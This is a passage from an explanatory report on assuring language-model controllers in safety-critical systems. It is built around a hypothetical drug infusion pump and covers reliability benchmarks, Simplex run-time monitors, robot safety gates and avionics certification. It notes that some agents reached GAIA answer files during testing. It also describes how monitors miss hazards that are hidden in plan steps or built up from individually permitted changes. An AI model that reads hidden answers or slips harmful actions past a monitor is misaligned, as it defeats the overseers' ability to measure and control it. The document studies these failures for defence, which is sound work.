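| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% / 79.5% | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% / 80.8% | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.86 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. That conclusion is fair for consistency. In Princeton's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku is as consistent as Gemini 3.5 Flash and much more consistent than GPT-5.5, because it repeatedly fails the same questions. But the Brier score improved a great deal. The overall score also understates progress because it includes robustness to faults, on which Claude 3 Haiku had already scored the maximum of 1.00.

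The gains also differ between the benchmarks. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 clearly improved on its predecessor. Accuracy rose from 60 percent in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 80 percent in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while calibration rose from 0.73 to 0.89 and overall reliability from 0.81 to 0.89. On GAIA, the team found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than the models they replaced. The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026, so current models may perform better than its results show.

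Confidence ratings remain a weak basis for deciding when to call in a person. An agent that succeeds on a share *a* of tasks and always states *a* as its confidence would score 1 − *a*(1 − *a*) on the Brier metric. At GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench, that score would be 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, so its ratings added very little. Gemini 3.5 Flash would have scored higher on both benchmarks by stating its average accuracy every time. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows that discrimination on GAIA fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

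Most models performed well when tools failed but varied widely in how they handled reworded instructions. Across runs, they were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. The newest models broke fewer rules, though GPT-5.5 still broke at least one in about 6 percent of τ-bench tasks. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. A separate program could often catch such mistakes with simple arithmetic, much as version B's monitor catches a rate above the ceiling.

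Measurement mistakes can also distort such results. The team's original formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. Some agents could also reach the GAIA answers, which were in a file on the test machine and on public websites. The team corrected the formula and blocked access to the answers before publishing the final results.

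### Succeeding every time

A pump has to make good decisions all night, so its makers need to know how often a whole series of decisions goes well. The measure pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If runs are independent and each run of a task succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k for that task is *p*^k, and the overall score is the average across tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting results in this form.

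Systems with the same average accuracy can differ widely in pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row on a task. Consider three systems that each average 90 percent. If every task succeeds 90 percent of the time, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If half of the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80 percent of the time, it is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8⁸, or 0.58. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, it is 0.90, more than double the first figure.

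For version B, an eight-hour shift includes 96 decisions. If a model proposes the right rate 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 38 percent chance of making no wrong proposals during the shift.

Retries complicate this because the model may try several times within one five-minute decision, and one good proposal is enough. Pass@k measures the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. A model with *p* = 0.9 has a pass@3 of 0.999. But this helps the patient only if the monitor can tell the good proposal from the bad ones, and all 96 decisions in a shift still have to turn out well. A manufacturer that advertises pass@k for a pump leaves out these requirements, which are harder to meet.

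### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should give the same output.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but results still varied between runs. They attribute the remaining variation to how computers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 and 0.4 and then 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Adding 100 and 0.4 first gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.

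A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the hardware divides up the work, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. A pump that relies on a shared server could therefore propose a different rate because another hospital sent more requests that minute.

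Many of the tested models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Users cannot set the temperature of these models, so their results reflect both arithmetic effects and random sampling.

Engineers can remove the arithmetic variation by using software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, though this is usually slower. They can also give the pump its own server, process one request at a time, and keep the model, software and hardware fixed. Either approach lets them reproduce a failure, which is very important in an accident investigation.

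A deterministic model can still propose a harmful rate, and it will do so every time the same readings occur. It may behave quite differently when blood pressure is 61 instead of 62. Determinism can also make retries useless, because the model will repeat a rejected proposal until time runs out unless the reason for the rejection changes its input. Version A avoids most of these problems because it runs no language model at the bedside.

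### Computing the odds without sampling

When a model's output is sampled at random, running the model many times gives only an estimate of how often it violates a constraint. *Beaver* (2026) describes a tool, BEAVER, that instead computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that the output satisfies the constraint. BEAVER can do this because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

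The constraint has to be *prefix-closed*, which means that if an output satisfies it, every beginning of that output does too. No continuation can therefore repair a beginning that breaks the constraint. Version B's ceiling is prefix-closed when the model writes the rate as a whole number. If 131 is acceptable, so are 13 and 1, and appending digits to 140 cannot bring it back below the ceiling. A minimum rate of 20 is not prefix-closed as it stands, because 128 is acceptable but its first digit, 1, is below the minimum.

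BEAVER stores a tree of the answer beginnings it has explored and tracks which ones it still has to extend. Suppose that, for a given set of readings, it has found complete answers under the ceiling with a total probability of 0.90 and answers over the ceiling with a total probability of 0.06. The remaining 0.04 is unresolved, so the probability that the model respects the ceiling must lie between 0.90 and 0.94. Exploring more of the tree narrows this range, and both limits are valid at every stage.

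The developers tested BEAVER on secure code generation, privacy and correctness tasks with several language models. With the same computing budget, its bounds were six to eight times tighter than those of the methods they compared it with, and it identified three to four times as many high-risk cases.

These results weaken the claim that only observation can show how a model behaves. But the calculation applies to one prompt at a time, and the number of possible blood-pressure histories is enormous. The calculation also covers only the language model. Version B's monitor would stop every proposal above the ceiling anyway, so for the pump BEAVER's main use would be to forecast how often the monitor would reject a proposal, and therefore how often the pump might need its fallback.

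### What a paired system should report

Suppose the makers of version B run it beside an ordinary pump, without letting it control the drug, for 10,000 decisions, or about 35 days of treatment. The model makes 11,000 proposals, because some decisions need more than one. Clinicians who cannot see the monitor's verdicts then judge which proposals were right. All the results are invented.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Result |
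|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted proposals / all proposals | 9,900 / 11,000 = 90% |
| False acceptance rate | Wrong proposals accepted / all wrong proposals | 90 / 990 = 9.1% |
| False rejection rate | Right proposals refused / all right proposals | 200 / 10,010 = 2.0% |
| Fallback rate | Decisions without an accepted proposal in time / all decisions | 100 / 10,000 = 1.0% |
| Time to acceptance | Time from the readings to an accepted rate | Half within 3 seconds, 95% within 7 |

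The acceptance rate alone could mislead, because a monitor that accepted everything would score 100 percent. The false acceptance rate shows how well the monitor catches mistakes. The share of *accepted* proposals that are wrong matters more for the patient, and here it is 90 out of 9,900, or about one in 110. That share depends on both the model and the monitor, so a manufacturer should report it alongside the false acceptance rate. If every wrong pump rate were dangerous, the pump would cause a dangerous failure about every nine hours, roughly a million times the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

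The 100 decisions that ended in the fallback have no time to acceptance, but leaving them out would make the system look faster than it is, so the manufacturer should count them as taking more than ten seconds. It should also report every rate separately for each type of patient. A fallback rate of 1 percent may be acceptable if the cases are scattered among stable patients, but not if most of them occur when blood pressure collapses.

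False rejections are harder to count in live use than false acceptances, because nobody sees what would have happened if the pump had used a rejected rate. A trial alongside an ordinary pump has a similar weakness, because the patient receives the ordinary pump's rates and nobody sees how the patient would respond to version B's.

### Benchmarks and the patients a pump will treat

Changing airline bookings has little in common with treating low blood pressure, so it is fair to question how well benchmark scores apply to a pump. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, and that the same models might give different results with other software around them.

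Reliability engineers deal with this problem by using an *operational profile*, a list of the kinds of demand a system will meet and how often each occurs. They measure the failure rate for each kind and weight it by its share of real use. Suppose that 95 percent of version B's decisions concern stable patients, 4 percent concern patients whose pressure is slowly falling, and 1 percent concern patients whose pressure is collapsing. If the failure rates are 0.1, 1 and 20 percent, then

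overall failure rate = 0.95 · 0.001 + 0.04 · 0.01 + 0.01 · 0.20 = 0.00335, or about 0.34 percent.

A benchmark with equal numbers of all three kinds of decision would give a failure rate of 7 percent. On a ward where collapses made up 5 percent of decisions and stable patients 91 percent, the same pump would fail 1.1 percent of the time. Each average is correct, but only for its own mix of patients. The calculation also shows where to improve the pump, since the rarest kind of decision causes 60 percent of the failures in the original mix.

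This reply works better for a pump than for a general-purpose agent. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such agents have no fixed range of demands, no agreed definition of failure and no settled operating conditions. For a pump that gives one drug to adults in intensive care, a manufacturer can specify all three and use records from existing pumps to estimate how often each kind of demand occurs. Reweighting results from airline-booking tasks cannot show how well a model makes blood-pressure decisions, so a public benchmark can help a manufacturer choose a model but cannot justify putting it in a pump.

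The profile may also change once the pump is in use. If nurses come to trust it, they may use it for sicker patients than they did the old pumps. To notice this, the hospital has to record how many decisions the pump makes and for whom, as well as what goes wrong. Pan and colleagues find that operators of AI systems rarely record such exposure data, so they can count incidents but can't calculate a failure rate.

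## The view that the model must be contained at run time or kept out

Measuring a whole system takes months, and the results can stop applying when a hospital's patients change or the manufacturer replaces the model. Many control engineers would rather build version B so that its safety doesn't depend on how well the language model performs. Some would *contain* the model, letting it act only under a simple, verified monitor and while a verified fallback could still take over. Others would *exclude* language models from every function that safety depends on.

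Containment requires more than a sound verifier, because the monitor must also establish that the system could recover if all the model's later proposals were useless.

### A simple controller that guards a complex one

The classic design for containment is Simplex, which combines a capable controller, a monitor and a simpler verified controller. Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to controllers based on deep learning.

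Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove anything about a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without letting it add, delete or change any item, and check in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combined system always sorts correctly, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

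Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple controller could still stabilise the machine after the command. The system rejects any command that might make this impossible and allows all others, even though some may be wrong. In the Boeing 777, for example, the main flight-control software is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under Sha's rule, the main software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the older laws can handle.

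Sha's other example is an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify a patient in pain, yet regulators expect the pump to be safe whatever the patient does. Version B puts a language model in the patient's place. In both cases, the fallback has to work on time, and faults in the unverified part must not be able to corrupt it.

### The switching condition

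Let *x* be the state of the patient and the pump when the model proposes an action *u*. Let *N*(*x*, *u*) be the set of states that could result by the next decision, allowing for everything the engineers are unsure about. Let *K* be the set of states from which the fallback, if it took over at once, could keep the system safe. The monitor lets the proposal run only if

*N*(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *K*.

Suppose the system starts in *K*. After an accepted proposal, the next state is also in *K*. After a rejection, the fallback takes over from a state in *K*, where by definition it can keep the system safe. By induction, no sequence of proposals can lead to harm, provided that nothing harmful can happen between two decisions.

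Version B's monitor doesn't apply this condition. Its two rules, the ceiling and the 20 percent limit, take no account of the patient's blood pressure. To add the condition, the manufacturer would need some facts about patients. The following are invented:

- The patient is safe while blood pressure stays between 55 and 110 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).
- Each extra millilitre per hour raises the pressure by half a mmHg within five minutes, and each millilitre less lowers it by the same amount.
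- Apart from the drug's effect, the pressure drifts by at most 4 mmHg in five minutes, up or down.
- The fallback holds the last rate and calls the nurse, who arrives within ten minutes.

While the nurse is on the way, the pressure can drift by 8 mmHg, so *K* runs from 63 to 102. If the pressure is *p* and the model proposes to change the rate by *d*, the next reading will be within 4 mmHg of *p* + *d*/2. The monitor should therefore accept the proposal only if

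67 ≤ *p* + *d*/2 ≤ 98.

The pressure can go at most 4 mmHg outside *K* between decisions, which is still safe. Suppose the pressure is 70, the pump is running at 120 millilitres per hour, and the model proposes 112. That rate satisfies both existing rules, but *p* + *d*/2 is 66, so the new monitor rejects it. A proposal of 128 gives 74, and the monitor accepts it.

Now suppose that some patients' pressure can fall by 15 mmHg in five minutes. It could fall by 30 before the nurse arrives, so *K* shrinks to the range from 85 to 102. To stay in *K*, *p* + *d*/2 would have to be at least 100 and at most 98, which is impossible, so the monitor would have to refuse every proposal at every pressure. If the nurse always arrived within five minutes, the condition would become 85 ≤ *p* + *d*/2 ≤ 102. The pump could then work, but only by keeping every patient's pressure higher than many of them need,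 which takes more of the drug.

A better fallback would help more. A simple controller that raises the rate whenever the pressure drops could recover from states in which holding the last rate would fail. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) finds that, in Simplex systems generally, a safe switching rule can be no better than the engineers' description of the region from which the fallback can recover. Some designs use several fallback controllers so that the monitor can be less restrictive.

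The proof holds only if the limits on drift are correct, and those limits are claims about patients. It also establishes less than a clinician might want, because a model could satisfy the condition at every step while keeping a patient at 68 mmHg all night when 80 would have been better.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. The standards body ASTM set out requirements for it in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, which it wrote mainly for drones. F3269 applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through aviation's usual design checks, including machine learning. Around that function, the designer builds four parts that do have to meet those checks:

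- an *input manager*, which tests incoming data for errors and contradictions
- a *safety monitor*, which looks for misbehaviour
- a *recovery function*, which is the fallback
- a *switch*, which passes on the output of whichever function the monitor selects.

ASTM distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from a tighter threshold at which the recovery function takes over. For the pump, the bounds would be 55 and 110 mmHg, and the threshold would be inside that range. The gap between the threshold and the bounds has to allow for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. A wider gap causes more false alarms, so ASTM recommends specifying an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth.

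The designer must also calculate the system's *coverage*:

coverage = (states from which some fallback works) ∩ (states in which some monitor detects misbehaviour).

ASTM forbids use outside the coverage, but two situations that lie outside it will occur in intensive care. If version B's pressure sensor slips off, the monitor can't detect misbehaviour that depends on blood pressure. If the patient's blood pressure collapses, the monitor may detect the problem, but holding the last rate won't solve it.

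Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture ensures that this does not affect safety. For version B, that is true only within the coverage. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. A poor model would keep triggering the fallback, and the patient would depend on the fallback each time.

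### Monitors for robots that follow a language model

A system much like version B already exists in research. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes small language models trained to imitate an existing insulin controller. Each model reads a description of the patient's glucose history, meals and recent insulin, then proposes a dose and gives a reason. A deterministic program checks every dose against fixed limits before the pump acts.

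Researchers have measured more about monitors for robots. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether these monitors stop dangerous instructions, using 230 commands for robots that fetch objects, move around and assist people. Some commands were safe, some unsafe, and some lacked the information needed to tell.

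Their own system, SafeGate, uses a language model to list the hazards of each command, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask the user a question. They compared it with SELP and RoboGuard, which check robot plans against rules written in *temporal logic*, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. They also had two language models judge the commands directly.

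| System | Unsafe commands accepted, of 100 | Safe commands accepted, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

In 30 more simulated scenarios, all hazardous, SafeGate authorised none and RoboGuard authorised 28. In ten of them, the danger came from something the command left unspecified. For example, "Bring the bottle to the person" breaks no rule, but the bottle might contain bleach. SELP authorised all ten.

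The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule-based systems. As Obi and colleagues note, SELP was designed on the assumption that the command is safe. SafeGate doesn't contain its language model in Sha's sense, because its fixed rules can act only on hazards the model has listed. If the model overlooks the bleach, the rules will authorise the command. Obi and colleagues did not report how long the hazard analysis takes.

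The delay matters because the time a robot spends diagnosing a problem can cause the collision it is trying to prevent, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out. Checking a plan against a logical rule is much faster. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, timed RoboGuard's check at about half a millisecond. At that speed, the check would leave the language model nearly all of version B's ten seconds.

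None of these experiments tested the switching condition, so they provide little evidence of how well a full Simplex design would work. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial operators, also separates the model from an independent evaluator, but acknowledges that this doesn't give it the formal guarantees of a verified run-time system.

### Hidden steps, distant promises and accumulated harm

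A monitor can have the right rule, apply it correctly and still accept a dangerous action because the danger isn't in the data it receives. Das and colleagues showed this with RoboGuard and SPINE, a planner based on a language model. The rule was that the robot must never enter a construction area. The plan was to go to the laboratory, and the only route led through the construction area. RoboGuard accepted the plan because its list of actions didn't include the construction area.

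They first built 12 cases of this kind, and the monitor missed the hazard in all 12. They then ran 14 cases in which SPINE wrote the plans and RoboGuard generated the rules. Five gave no verdict because the two programs used different formats for inspection commands. Of the other nine plans, five were safe, and RoboGuard accepted them. The remaining four led through the construction area, and RoboGuard stopped the two that mentioned the area and accepted the two that didn't. The tests used stored maps and no moving robot.

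Das and colleagues' remedy, GARV, expands each high-level action into the places the robot would pass through and checks every route the navigation software is allowed to choose. It caught all 12 constructed hazards. Its guarantee depends on the map and on the description of how the robot chooses routes, so an outdated map can make it worthless. In Version B, too, a command's effect can differ from what was intended. If the motor runs 8 percent fast, an accepted rate of 128 millilitres per hour delivers about 138, above the ceiling of 131. The monitor would need a flow sensor to detect this.

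Rules about the future cause a different problem, because a monitor has only the record so far. It can detect a violation of the rule that the rate never exceeds the ceiling as soon as one excessive rate is recorded. But it can never detect a violation of the rule that the pressure *eventually* returns to normal, since the pressure might still do so later. Engineers can add a deadline, for example that the pressure must be back above 65 within 15 minutes. The monitor can then detect a violation, but only after the patient has had low blood pressure for 15 minutes.

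Ferrando recommends monitors that forecast violations, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built one in *ProbGuard*. They give the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent breaks no rule when it leaves to fetch a parcel, but the risk of a violation grows with every minute it is away. ProbGuard estimates from recorded runs how often the agent moves from one kind of situation to another. In one set of recordings, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 steps, so ProbGuard assigns that change a probability of 17 percent. It uses many such figures to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

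In household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed 80 percent as many tasks as before. The strictest setting, which halted the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 94 percent but reduced task completion further. ProbGuard took less than 50 milliseconds per check. In simulated driving it took about 100 milliseconds, and it warned of collisions and traffic violations up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms. These results are useful for a household robot, but a monitor that misses 6 percent of unsafe behaviour isn't reliable enough for a pump. The forecasts also come from recordings of one agent, so the manufacturer would have to collect new recordings after changing the model.

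Harm can also build up from steps that are each permitted. Version B's monitor allows increases of up to 20 percent, so the model could raise the rate from 50 to 60, 72, 86, 103 and then 123 millilitres per hour. The rate would more than double in 25 minutes without breaking either rule. A limit on the total rise per hour would prevent this, but the monitor would have to store past rates and do arithmetic on them, which basic temporal logic cannot express. The insulin system handles a similar problem by limiting *insulin on board*, the amount still active from earlier doses. The switching condition also catches accumulated harm if the engineers define the state *x* to include whatever accumulates.

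### Proving the monitor's own code

Containment depends heavily on the monitor, so a bug in the monitor's code could make it fail. NASA researchers write monitors for experimental drones and other vehicles in a language called Copilot, which compiles to C. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe their tool CopilotVerifier, which proves for each monitor that the C code matches the Copilot original.

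One of their examples is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18 degrees, and off when it rises above 21. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream. The C program stores only the latest five, overwriting the oldest each time, and uses an index to keep track of its place. The two programs correspond when the five stored numbers equal the matching part of the stream. CopilotVerifier proves three things:

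- The two programs start in corresponding states.
- From any pair of corresponding states, one step of each program leads to another corresponding pair.
- At each step, both programs trigger the same actions with the same values.

A relation with these properties is a *bisimulation*. By induction, the two programs behave identically for every sequence of temperatures. For the thermostat, the tool breaks the proof into 49 small logical statements and passes them to an SMT solver.

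Running the tool on Copilot's own test examples revealed several bugs in the compiler. Some of the generated code used memory unsafely, and some behaved incorrectly. In one case, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A pump monitor that used this function to detect rate increases would have treated an unchanged rate as an increase. The developers have since fixed these bugs.

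CopilotVerifier took just under a year to build, and the team used it on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team relied on random tests and measurements to check limits on running time and memory. The proof depends on the Clang compiler, which translates the C code, and on a mathematical model of Clang's output. CopilotVerifier treats operations on decimal numbers as unknown functions and checks only that both programs apply the same operations in the same order. Version B's monitor could avoid this last weakness by using whole numbers.

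This is strong evidence that engineers can make a small monitor's code trustworthy with reasonable effort. But CopilotVerifier doesn't address whether the monitor checks the right thing. A proof of RoboGuard's code, for example, would not have revealed the route through the construction area.

### Keeping the model out

Some engineers conclude from such gaps that a language model shouldn't be in the loop. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) write in *GURU* that language models have "no place automating consequential safety decisions", although they can help people express what they want and review evidence. Their company sells an alternative in which specialised learned models make suggestions, fixed rules check them, and validated physics software makes the decision. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, by Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, discusses the related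 principle of keeping safety systems separate from control systems.

The case for exclusion starts from the idea that safety is a property of the whole system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999 even though its legs and software both met their specifications. The software probably mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for contact with the ground and shut off the engines too early.

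Version B could fail in the same way if a patient's pressure collapses and the model correctly proposes a 50 percent increase. The monitor enforces the 20 percent rule, and the pump holds the last rate. The nurse, who has already answered three unnecessary calls that night, finishes with another patient first. The patient whose pressure collapsed is harmed, even though the model, monitor and pump all worked correctly.

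That example also shows why refusal can be dangerous. Many containment systems treat stopping as safe. For instance, once SafeGate's run-time monitor detects a violation, it halts the robot and rejects every later action. Stopping is sensible for a robot carrying towels, but not for a pump whose patient still needs the drug.

People may also come to rely too much on checked output. In the invented trial of version B, about one accepted rate in 110 was wrong, so a nurse confirming each rate would see a wrong one about every nine hours and would have reason to stay alert. If the manufacturer made wrong rates a hundred times rarer, one would appear about every 38 days of treatment. A nurse who has confirmed thousands of correct rates in a row is unlikely to work out the next one by hand. This is a particular problem if the nurse is part of the fallback. ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery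 function, but the designer must then account for the time that person takes to notice and respond.

Official guidance gives some support to keeping the model out. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 2024 gap assessment, expects physics-based models to be used in roles that matter for safety. The assessment lists several weaknesses of AI, including opacity, problems with rare inputs and the lack of any way to tell whether an output is right. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part marks using artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at integrity levels 2 to 4.

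Supporters of containment can answer most of this. The IEC's entry concerns AI that corrects faults, not a model whose every proposal has to pass an independent check. The same table recommends monitors on a separate computer at those levels. The expectation that physics-based models will make the safety decisions still allows for a language model that only makes proposals. Leveson's point also applies to conventional software, and the Mars lander had no AI on board. Sha's morphine pump shows that engineers already accept an unverifiable component when the system around it is good enough.

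A better fallback would address the danger of refusal. If version B fell back on a conventional controller that adjusts the dose by itself, then when a proposal was refused, the patient would still get roughly the same treatment as without the language model. But the manufacturer would have to build and verify that controller anyway, so the language model would have to add enough benefit to justify a more complicated system. On the Boeing 777, the newer software delivered better flight control over a wide range of conditions. The manufacturer of version B would have to show a comparable benefit for patients.

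Grosvenor and colleagues doubt that there is such a benefit, at least in their field. They compared five methods of estimating the risk of collisions in orbit. A specialised learned model working under validated physics software scored highest, ahead of language models trained for the same task. This is a company's test of its own product in a field far from medicine, but it raises a reasonable question about version B, because adjusting one drug from a few numerical readings doesn't obviously call for a system trained on text.

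Excluding the model doesn't solve over-reliance and may make it worse. If the manufacturer removed the model from the control loop and had it advise the nurse instead, the model would still influence the dose, and the only check would be a busy person's judgement. Keeping the monitor between the nurse's entry and the pump would help, whether or not a model had suggested the rate.

The two camps may also agree about version A, where no language model runs near the patient. Zheng and colleagues want language models to help build such systems but not control them directly, and they want the models' output checked independently wherever engineers can specify what is correct. The proved dose-limit code fits this. A stricter supporter of exclusion could object that a model that writes the dose limit has already shaped a safety function, and that a person should write those two lines of code. Writing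 them by hand would take the manufacturer very little effort.

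## The view of certification bodies: evidence in proportion to reliance

A certification body cares less about who wrote those two lines of code than about how thoroughly somebody checked them before anyone relied on them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), wrote in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that the effort put into assurance should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. *Tool qualification* is the formal demonstration that people can rely on a tool without rechecking its output. A tool may not need it if others fully and independently verify the output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

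The same language model can therefore need no evidence of its own in one job and a great deal in another. In version A, a proof checker examines its work, so nobody has to trust the model. But if an engineer asks the model for a drug's maximum dose and copies the answer into the drug library unchecked, the pump relies on the model directly, and under EASA's principle the manufacturer would have to qualify the model.

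Much depends on the words "fully" and "independently". Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, verification is independent when someone other than the developer, or a tool in that person's place, carries it out. A proof checker meets this condition, but a language model that writes tests for its own code hardly does, because if it misread the requirement, the code and the tests will probably contain the same mistake.

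Full verification is harder to achieve. The contract for version A states which rate the code must return, but not what else the code may change. Code that returned the right rate but also overwrote the motor's calibration would satisfy the contract. Until the manufacturer adds a line forbidding the code to change anything else, it is relying on the model not to write code that does.

Once that gap is closed, the makers of version A need evidence about the contract, the proof checker and the compiler, but little about the model.

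### What DO-178C requires of the code

Aviation has the most detailed rules for evidence of this kind, and they show how much evidence can be required, although they do not govern infusion pumps. DO-178C (2011) sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). If a failure of the dose limit could kill one patient, the limit would probably be classified as level B. The standard lists 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E, and it requires independent verification for more of them at the higher levels.

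The manufacturer has to support each objective with evidence, such as records of reviews, analyses and tests. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), this evidence has to show that engineers traced every system requirement through the software requirements to the source code and the test cases, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Auditors treat code that no requirement calls for as a defect, even if it works correctly.

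This rule matters for language models because they often add code that nobody requested, such as a logging routine or a second check. A proof checker would accept the extra code as long as the contract still held, but an auditor would make the manufacturer remove it or write a requirement for it.

Dantas and colleagues estimate that certifying a complex avionics system at level A costs more than $25 million and takes five or more years. Developers at that level produce between 3 and 12 lines of code a day, at about $100 a line, because most of their time goes into producing evidence. A model that only writes code faster therefore saves very little time. To save much, it would also have to write the proofs and tracing records in a form that others can check.

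### When a proof may replace a test

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out when a proof may replace a review or a test. Normally, testers must also show that their tests exercised the structure of the code. At level B, the tests must make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. For the dose limit, this would take one test in which the requested rate is below the limit and one in which it is not.

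A manufacturer that wants to use a proof instead must show that the method is sound and justify every assumption the proof makes. For example, Version A's proof assumes a concentration between 1 and 1,000, so the manufacturer must show that no other part of the pump's software can pass a zero to the dose-limit code. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must also show that compilation preserved the property or verify the compiled program separately.

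Proofs can even replace structural coverage measurement, but only if the manufacturer shows that they cover every requirement completely and that the set of requirements is itself complete. The manufacturer must also show that the program contains no code without a purpose and no unintended data flow. The overwritten motor calibration is an unintended data flow, so checking for such flows should reveal it even if the contract does not forbid it.

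Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about a mathematical model of the processor cannot show that the software sends the motor its rate in the wrong units.

### Qualifying the checker

DO-330 covers software tools. A tool needs qualification if the manufacturer uses it to skip, shorten or automate a step that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output. The tool qualification level (TQL), from 1 (most demanding) to 5, depends on the level of the software and on what a fault in the tool could do.

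| What a fault in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the installed software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the manufacturer also uses the tool's verdict to justify skipping other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other steps skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If nobody verifies the code that a language model writes for level B software, the model would need to be qualified at TQL-2. The manufacturer would need written requirements for the model, a design that follows from them, and an implementation that engineers can trace to the design. Nobody can trace a language model's billions of parameters to requirements, so qualifying one at this level is not realistic at present.

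The proof checker is easier to qualify. If the manufacturer uses it only to automate a review and still runs all the usual tests, the checker needs TQL-5. That level mainly requires the manufacturer to state what the tool should do and show that it does so in the setting where engineers use it. If the manufacturer also drops tests because of the proof, the checker needs TQL-4.

The checker gets a lower qualification level because it can miss an error in the pump but cannot introduce one. That reasoning suits a human developer better than a language model, which may, over repeated attempts, produce an error that the checker misses. TQL-5 may therefore be too lenient for a checker paired with a language model, and the manufacturer would be wise to do more than the table requires.

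### A verifier that keeps changing

Checkers can miss errors. Dantas and colleagues report that, in firmware from the chip designer ARM, the model checker ESBMC found 23 violations that CBMC, the closest comparable tool, had missed. One was a critical mistake in converting a memory address to a number. A manufacturer that relied on CBMC alone would have accepted a faulty program as correct.

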